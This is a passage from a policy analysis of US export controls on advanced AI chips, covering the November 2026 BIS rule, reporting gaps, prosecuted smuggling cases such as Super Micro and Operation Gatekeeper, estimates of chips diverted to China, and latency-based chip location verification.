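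One exemption does require suppliers to report on rented computing power. Katten notes that the licence requirement doesn't apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, if the supplier gives BIS the customer's name, the amount of TPP and details of its checks. However, Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction suggesting that operators serving these systems will need a licence after 90 days, so suppliers can't yet be sure how the exemption works.

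The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new powers to regulate this kind of rental. If a court rules that BIS lacked those powers, exporters may lose their strongest reason to collect information about tenants.

### Newly licensed countries and monthly reports

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have an elevated risk of diversion. The shipment to Malaysia therefore needs a licence, whoever the data centre's tenants are. Transfers within any of these countries need one too.

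The law firms disagree about the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement there, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster, Katten, the National Law Review and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) name only the other five countries. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that an earlier measure, from July, would let the Emirati government obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. BIS could have used the exception for preapproved entities to fit the July change into the new rule, but none of the summaries explains the difference, and the UAE's position remains unclear.

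In the five countries that all the summaries name, a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence if the exporter files a monthly report. The report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product and its classification, the TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so an exporter that ships on 1 December 2026 must report by 4 January 2027. By comparison, reports on nuclear equipment are quarterly.

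The National Law Review's list of what the report must contain doesn't include serial numbers. BIS will know that 1,024 chips went to an American company's site in Johor, but if officials later find an H200 in Shenzhen, they can't tell from the report whether it was one of those chips and will have to ask the manufacturer. The report also records a shipment only once and doesn't confirm each month that the chips are still at the site.

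### Model weights

The same rule removed an export control on weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created. The control covered the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers do not publish the weights. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the framework would also have set security standards for storing these models abroad, while leaving developers free to publish weights.

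A related provision extended the control to some models trained abroad with American technology. If BIS had enforced the control, a Chinese tenant that trained such a model in Malaysia would have needed a licence to send the closed weights to China. Now the tenant can send the model out of Malaysia without a comparable export record, even though shipping the chips there created one.

The old control would not have covered every model trained on rented chips. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A tenant below the new computing threshold would therefore have been unlikely to reach the old threshold for weights.

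BIS never enforced the control, so removing it only meant that the government would not gain a record of lawful transfers. An official who finds a suspicious copy of a model abroad will need the developer's records to establish whether anyone authorised it.

### What the reports miss

The paperwork for the Malaysian shipment can be accurate on delivery and misleading a week later. If the buyer resells the 128 servers over several orders, each resale within Malaysia or to another country may need a licence, but a smuggler won't apply for one. The original documents on file will still show a lawful delivery.

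A false end user is harder to detect when the company is real. It may have an office, a bank account and a lease on data-centre space, and it may even keep the servers installed long enough to pass an inspection. Ownership checks can expose a Chinese parent, but not a local director who holds the shares for someone else. Even a prominent buyer can come under suspicion after it has received chips. US officials, for example, have reportedly wanted to restrict Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer.

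BIS has also chosen to leave a gap in American rules on ownership. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. BIS wrote a rule extending these restrictions to some of the listed organisations' affiliates, then suspended it for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PRIA's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell*, a page on a policy-summary website, lists a later notice extending the suspension to 10 January 2027. The chip controls already cover companies with a Chinese parent, so the suspension matters most when a listed organisation has its headquarters outside China.

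A foreign-owned company can also buy chips inside the United States, where the seller needs no export licence and makes no customs declaration for a domestic sale. The seller breaks the law if it knows the buyer intends to smuggle the chips out, but it may have little reason to suspect an ordinary-looking company. The first official record would be an export declaration, which a smuggler can falsify or omit. The November rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because the rule's licence requirements apply to exports and to transfers abroad.

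A Singaporean company could act as an intermediary, renting the Malaysian servers from their operator to train a model for a client in China. The rule covers this if the exporter has reason to know about it, but the exporter is three contracts away from the client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they need. Even if they did, a tenant could describe the model as its own. The operator would see heavy use of the chips but wouldn't necessarily know who was paying for the work.

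All these reports concern chips that American law covers. Huawei can sell its own chips in China without an American exporter declaring anything. If it sold them to a data centre in Malaysia, the best records would be in China and Malaysia. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American law, which gives foreign buyers a reason not to disclose them. Huawei's limited production keeps this gap smaller for now, but it could grow.

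### Reports from the importing side

A country that receives chips can collect information that the exporter doesn't have. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring anyone who exports powerful American AI chips, or moves them through the country, to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. This creates a record of onward shipments that a dishonest buyer's paperwork would otherwise leave out. However, smuggled chips are recorded only if the smuggler declares them or a customs officer inspects the right shipment.

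In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would also have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia does this, officials could compare a data centre's disclosed imports with the exporter's records. Serial numbers would make the comparison much more useful, but the minister is not reported to have mentioned them.

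Electricity use offers a partial check on whether the chips are running. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 128 servers in the example would need about 1.3 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the data centre held only these servers and used almost no electricity, inspectors would have reason to question the operator. In a 100-megawatt data centre, however, removing all 128 servers would cut consumption by little more than 1%, which normal variation could easily hide. An operator could also replace the missing servers with older machines that use as much power.

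Malaysia has reasons both to collect this information and to be careful about using it. Data centres bring investment, and close scrutiny could send customers elsewhere. But BIS will consider the quality of a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when it reviews licences. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions. A government under this pressure may give Washington better information, but it could become reluctant to publicise a case that makes its controls look weak.

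### Would a registry fix the gaps?

Some proposals would create records after the first sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exporters to notify BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had moved from its authorised location. It would also require chips to have a way to verify their location. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a fuller system in a 2023 CNAS working paper, in which a registry would record who held each chip and inspectors would check a random sample. Another approach would restrict sales of controlled chips to certified distributors, who would be audited and could lose their certification.

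The proposals address different gaps.

| Gap | Notice of each transfer | Registry with random visits | Certified distributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale after delivery | Helps only if someone reports the resale | Leaves a false entry that a visit could expose | Covers the distributor's sale, but not the buyer's |
| False end user | Records the name the buyer gives | A visit may find that the chips are missing | A careful distributor may refuse the order |
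| Purchase inside the United States | Helps if domestic sales must be reported too | Helps if domestic buyers must register | Helps if domestic sellers need certification |
| Rental through an intermediary | No help unless rental counts as a transfer | Shows where the chip is, but not who uses it | Little help after delivery |
| Huawei chips | No help without Huawei or the buyer | No help without Huawei or the buyer | No help |

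A registry seems the most useful of the three because it would give inspectors the list they now lack. It would also make an undeclared resale riskier. If someone in China later requested a repair for a chip registered in Malaysia, the manufacturer could see at once that the entry was wrong. A smuggler could avoid repairs, but would then have to replace broken chips.

The industry has mainly objected that tighter controls would drive customers away. In December 2024 the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), an American trade group, wrote to the White House about the planned worldwide licensing system. Its letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), argued that restricting chips could alienate partners, slow growth in emerging economies and give China more influence there. This objection to limiting supply is weaker against a registry,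 which would let honest buyers have as many chips as before. Still, a foreign government or company might not want Washington to keep an inventory of its computing power.

The direct cost of keeping records looks small. If recording each transfer took $50 of staff time, that would be less than 0.2% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Random visits would cost much more per site, but the government could pay for them, and only a small sample of buyers would need a visit.

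Some lost sales would also be a sign that the system was working. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025, which would be worth about $16 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. The manufacturer is paid for a chip whether or not the buyer later smuggles it, so companies that complain about lost revenue may be counting some sales that the controls are meant to prevent, even if they did not know the buyer was dishonest.

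Certification would probably disrupt honest trade more. BIS's existing scheme for approving chip designers shows how this can happen. The agency postponed one of its deadlines from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight warns that the November rule will immediately disrupt business for some designers that still lack approval, including companies in Israel. A similar scheme for distributors could leave small resellers waiting for approval while large ones took their customers. Certified distributors would also still have to rely on buyers to tell the truth.

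In 2024 BIS created a programme to vet foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approved operators would have had to accept on-site reviews and file regular reports. The November rule abolished the programme, though companies can still apply under BIS's general scheme for trusted buyers.

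## How have diverted chips been found, and how many have not?

A buyer who lies consistently can pass all of an exporter's paperwork checks, but American investigators have still caught several. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Several of the accused deny the charges, and Megaspeed, the best-known company under suspicion, has not been charged.

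### Super Micro's servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The US Department of Justice, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accused them of using false documents, dummy servers and roundabout shipping routes to hide that the servers were going to China.

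Prosecutors allege a scheme, starting around October 2023, in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers that others repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors put the company's purchases at about $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025. They allege that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up in China, and that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the company supplied one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025.

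It is unclear from published accounts what first alerted investigators. Epoch AI says BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, so officials had some reason for suspicion by then. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that the buyer supposedly had in storage. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China, and that Sun and another broker had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

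The earlier check of 40 serial numbers had an 88% chance of exposing the removal of 50 chips out of 1,000. That chance falls to zero if the serial-number stickers from all the missing chips have been put on dummies. Switching on 40 randomly chosen machines would restore the 88% chance, provided the dummies don't start.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August 2026 that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

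### Could the Thai buyer have used the servers?

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, identifies the indictment's unnamed buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. US officials told Bloomberg Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its orders required.

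The figure can be reproduced from Epoch AI's estimate that $2.5 billion of servers contain about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At eight chips per server, that is 10,000 servers, which need 100 megawatts before cooling if each draws about 10 kilowatts. The half with B200s draw closer to 14 kilowatts each, which would raise the total to about 120 megawatts. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts Thailand's total data-centre capacity at only a few hundred megawatts, so a little-known company would have needed a large part of it.

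Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company argues that lenders accept servers as collateral, so a start-up can order them first and borrow against them to pay for the building.

That answer is fair for a first order but less convincing for later ones, because servers lose value while they sit in a warehouse. If $2.5 billion of servers have a useful life of five years, leaving them idle costs about $500 million a year. By the time OBON placed its later orders, it should have been able to show a lease or a grid connection for the servers it already had. A seller could ask for that evidence before shipping more, without refusing new companies outright.

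The capacity check is useful because it needs little from the buyer. The seller knows how many servers it has sold and how much power each one uses, and the local electricity company knows what it has connected. A shortfall doesn't show where the servers went, and the buyer might have rented space in another country. The check works only for large orders. Twenty-seven H100 servers, the size of one order in the California case below, need about 0.27 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply.

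### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents them to customers including China's Alibaba. Before the November 2026 rule, this was generally lawful if neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Officials therefore had to find out who controls the company as well as where its chips are. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China, and Grunewald notes reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

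The first warning came from Commerce Department staff, who noticed suspicious activity while looking for signs of diversion and opened an investigation in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials saw a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation.

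According to Thairath Online, journalists used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to work out that Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Late in 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and catalogued servers holding about 86,000 GPUs. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for, or 37% of the imports. At the average import price of about $33,800, the missing GPUs would be worth about $1.7 billion.

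Such a gap could have several innocent explanations. Some of the chips could have been in transit or in storage when Nvidia counted. Megaspeed could have resold some lawfully. The import figure could also count some chips twice, because a server that enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia may appear in both countries' import data. If 25,000 chips made that trip, the true total is 111,000 and the gap is half as large. Double counting would have to affect 50,000 chips to explain the whole gap.

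Nvidia has since given a different explanation. After visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to Grunewald. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not published the number it found. If "substantially" all means 95% of the 136,000 chips, 6,800 are still missing. If it means 99%, 1,360 are. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling any.

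A count made over several visits is also less reliable than one made on a single day, because the owner can move servers from a site that has been inspected to one that hasn't. Checking each serial number against the earlier list would expose this, unless someone had also moved the serial-number stickers. Grunewald adds that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of the eight said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Even if Nvidia did find nearly everything, that wouldn't explain why a rental company had tens of thousands of chips in warehouses, where they earn nothing.

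The "no sell" listing may not have stopped deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months afterwards. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated security warnings.

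The investigation began in 2024 and was still open in early December 2026, probably more than two years later. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have demanded information from Nvidia about Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers. They regard Nvidia as a witness, and either inquiry could end without further charges.

### Operation Gatekeeper

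The case that American officials call Operation Gatekeeper is much smaller, but court papers describe it in more detail. It took place largely inside the United States. According to The Wire China, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a shell company called Hao Global to order more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in several countries.

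In October 2024, Hsu made his first purchase of 60 circuit boards for $10.8 million. Each board held eight chips, so he bought 480 chips at $22,500 each. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong, apparently without difficulty.

The second order was for 300 boards, and this time the stated end user was an AI company in Thailand. A Hong Kong logistics company wired Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. Anyone who could see both payments would have had reason to doubt that the boards were for the Thai company. In February BIS agents detained the first part of this order when Hsu tried to export it through Atlanta. It isn't publicly clear why they stopped that shipment.

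The group then began sending chips to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who ran a small IT business, directed workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". Exporters declared the boxes as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, and from there they probably went to China.

In early May 2025 someone told agents that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later, and agents quietly removed the chips soon afterwards. The smugglers thought thieves had stolen them and offered a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, co-chief executive of a Virginia data-centre company, allegedly organised the team that checked the goods before payment. Agents watched the team compare the relabelled chips with photographs and received the ransom into a government account. They detained the goods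 again when three lorries came to collect them.

The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, about 14 months after the first purchase. Hsu has pleaded guilty. Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial when The Wire China published its account in early 2026. Lenovo, which prosecutors have not accused of taking part, says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork.

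The Justice Department's figure for chips smuggled in the Gatekeeper case is at least $160 million, including attempts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. At the average price of Hsu's order, those chips would have cost about $41 million, roughly a quarter of the Justice Department's figure. Gatekeeper is therefore a rare case in which investigators stopped most of the goods as well as detecting them.

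### The California servers

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a computer company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of selling servers to China, including to the Chinese government. Prosecutors date the shipments to 2023 and 2024, when exporting this hardware to Malaysia or Singapore required no licence. They allege that Lui gave manufacturers false documents naming users in those two countries, then had freight companies send the servers on to China.

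The published evidence consists mostly of ordinary business records. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers costing about $7.6 million and a packing list that shows them leaving for Kuala Lumpur. Soon after they arrived, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. Bank records show that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. If the email is genuine, the official had evidence of the diversion long before the indictment, but it is not known what the official did with it.

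It isn't publicly known what led investigators to Lui either. The charges came nearly two years or more after the alleged shipments, so the chips had probably done much of their useful work by then. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui, and court records did not yet list a lawyer for him.

### Where the first warnings came from

| First source | Case | Evidence that followed | Delay | Legal status |
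|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter record | None of the four, as far as the public record shows | | | |
| Government monitoring | Megaspeed | Nvidia's sales records, visit and interview in Singapore, Nvidia's audit | Investigation opened in 2024 and still open | No charges; company denies smuggling |
| Physical check | Gatekeeper, Atlanta shipment | Detained chips, order papers, payments | About 4 months after the first purchase | Hsu pleaded guilty |
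| Informant | Gatekeeper, New Jersey warehouse | Undercover visit, group chats, ransom payment | About 7 months after the first purchase | Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Journalist | Moonshot's reported rental of banned servers in China | Chinese financing filings | Unknown | Moonshot disputes the filings |
| Not public | Super Micro | BIS hold, warehouse inspection, camera footage | About 29 months from the alleged start to the indictment | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
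| Not public | Lui | Purchase order, packing list, emails, bank records | Nearly 2 years or more after the shipments described | Charged |

Bloomberg, as cited by Grunewald, reported that filings in China show Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. No American exporter would have a record of that sale or the rental.

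Exporters' records mattered in all four main cases, but mostly as evidence once an inquiry had begun. Investigators asked for Nvidia's sales data after they suspected Megaspeed, and Lenovo's compliance file contained the false end users that Hsu had supplied. The first row may be empty partly because companies that report their customers usually do so in private. The FBI thanked private-sector partners when it announced the Lui case, and Nvidia claimed, in a statement carried by NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

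Sellers also check on their customers. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell by December 2024 to verify that buyers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Prosecutors allege that some of the deception in the Super Micro case was aimed at the company's own auditors. Epoch AI mentions a Chinese broker, known only as William, whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless includes the order in its list of chips smuggled to China.

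Other governments have begun prosecuting cases. Singaporean prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chip to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

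### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of China's computing power. At the upper end, most of the country's AI chips would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

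Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. Both use simulations that repeatedly draw a value for each uncertain quantity to produce a range of possible totals.

The diversion method counts chips as they leave lawful trade. Epoch AI lists the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. For example, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers went to China, and it allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. It then divides by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

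The resale method instead starts with the market inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, which are values near the geometric mean of each range, they would sell 120,000 chips in a year. Epoch AI assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips.

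For 2025, the resale method uses a wider range of sellers and allows for larger ones between April and July. During those months, the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in that period, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

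Epoch AI averages the two estimates in each run of the simulation, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and a very high draw raises the average by more than a very low draw reduces it.

Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either method's, which is justified only if the two methods' errors tend to differ. They may not, because both methods depend heavily on what reporters can find, and the same chips can appear in both. Epoch AI doesn't know, for example, how many of the chips in the Financial Times investigation came from the Super Micro scheme. If both methods miss the same unreported imports, the true total could be at the high end of both ranges, and the averaged interval would be too narrow.

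### CNAS and ChinaTalk

The two other main public estimates come from CNAS and ChinaTalk. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the estimate as a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI reports its central figure as 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The figures below are from Epoch AI's comparison of the models, which puts CNAS's central value at 136,000.

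| Estimate, with 90% interval | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | None | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

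Epoch AI's two-year total of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI, citing the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times, assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumes more were H100s.

The three estimates agree well, given how wide their intervals are, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate directly on the CNAS paper, and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their 2024 sales from the same paper. If those dealers typically sold half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three estimates would be too high, although Epoch AI's diversion method would limit its error.

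### How much depends on the detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, which matches the figure it cites for tax evasion and is below the 33% it cites for corporate fraud. Its 90% range is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in one of the notes.

Dividing the known quantity by the assumed detection rate gives the total. The known quantity could be the full list of 282,000 H100-equivalents, as if every allegation were true and every chip had arrived. It could also be the smaller quantity implied by Epoch AI's own result, since a total of 530,000 at a 25% detection rate means that about 132,500 of the known H100-equivalents reached China. The simulation is more complicated than this, but the division shows how much the total depends on the assumed detection rate.

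| Share detected | Total if 282,000 known H100-equivalents arrived | Total if 132,500 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 221,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 166,000 |

With the smaller starting point, raising the detection rate from 25% to 80% removes about 364,000 H100-equivalents from the total, while lowering it from 25% to 10% adds about 795,000. The total is therefore more sensitive to reductions in the detection rate than to increases. The discrepancy between Epoch AI's text and its note affects only the low end of the estimate, where a detection rate of 60% gives a total 55,000 higher than a rate of 80%.

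The starting quantity is uncertain too. Super Micro and Megaspeed together make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list, or nearly 90%. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of them. Nvidia claimed to have found the missing chips after Epoch AI published, and if the claim is right, most or all of the Megaspeed entry should come off the list.

### Why the known cases mislead

Large operations are easier to notice than small ones. Suppose one ring smuggles 100,000 chips and a hundred rings smuggle 1,000 each, for a total of 200,000. If investigators catch the large ring and ten of the small ones, they have found 11 of 101 rings, about 11%, but 110,000 chips, or 55%. Someone who took 11% as the detection rate for chips would estimate a total of about a million, five times the true number. Epoch AI's list is similarly lopsided, so counting rings instead of chips could change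 the estimate a great deal.

The known cases also tend to involve people American investigators can reach. Gatekeeper ran through Texas, New York and New Jersey, and Lui worked near Los Angeles. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China how many more such schemes there are. Smugglers who buy servers in Taiwan, store them in Malaysia and employ no Americans are harder to prosecute in a US court, even if BIS hears about them.

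Recent smuggling is missing from Epoch AI's list because investigations take time. The Lui case, which involved shipments in 2023 and 2024, became public five months after Epoch AI finished the list. At the price of the 27-server order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 H100s. That would have added about 3% to the list, or less if a dealer already on it handled some of the same chips. But prosecutors could have several such cases from 2025 that they have not yet made public.

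Epoch AI also reasons that most smuggled chips go through middlemen, partly because all the diversion cases discovered so far did. This seems questionable because middlemen have to advertise or at least talk to customers, which makes them easier to find than a company that quietly imports chips for itself. If only half of the chips went through middlemen, instead of 82%, the resale estimate would rise from 700,000 to about 1.15 million.

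Press reports can also overstate smuggling, because reporters have more reason to publish a large allegation than to follow up when the chips turn out to be in a warehouse. According to Grunewald, The Information reported that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than half of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for all smuggling over two years. The allegation may be true, but it rests on the accounts of two people who know Huang, and the shipments could overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed says it obeys the law and that Huang has left the company.

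Trade records offer evidence that doesn't depend on an informant, but so far they have revealed very little. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average, which is a little less than Lui allegedly paid for one eight-chip server. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

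If two groups searched for smuggling independently, the overlap between their findings could be used to estimate the total number of operations, including those neither group found. Suppose one group finds 40 operations and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second group has found 12 of the first group's 40, or 30%. This suggests that it has found about 30% of all operations, so the total would be about 100. This method doesn't yet work for chips because journalists conceal their sources' names and prosecutors conceal the buyers' names, so nobody can match the lists. Reporters and investigators also follow up each other's leads, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

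Random end-use checks would avoid most of these problems, because the choice of sites would not depend on who had talked or how large the buyer was. The inspectors would have to switch the servers on. If BIS made the 60 random visits suggested earlier and found chips missing at three sites, the best estimate would be that chips were missing at 5% of all foreign sites, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The interval is wide, but it would come from measuring chip diversion instead of from an analogy with tax evasion.

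## Can a chip prove where it is?

An inspector sees the chips in a data centre only on the day of the visit. Location verification, a technical test of where a chip is, could repeat the check every day without travel. The best-developed version measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal sent over the internet. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate it as highly effective and less invasive than a visit, although nobody was using it to enforce export controls when they wrote.

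### Timing the reply

A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old answer.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away.

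These figures assume the signal goes through fibre. Radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to about 150 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply would still exclude Shenzhen, because the chip could be at most 1,500 km away, but a 20-millisecond reply would allow up to 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen.

The chip is usually much closer than the physical limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. A verifier could subtract a typical allowance for these delays to get a tighter estimate, but that would be risky because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, unusually fast private connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Such connections shouldn't fool a verifier who relies only on the physical limit.

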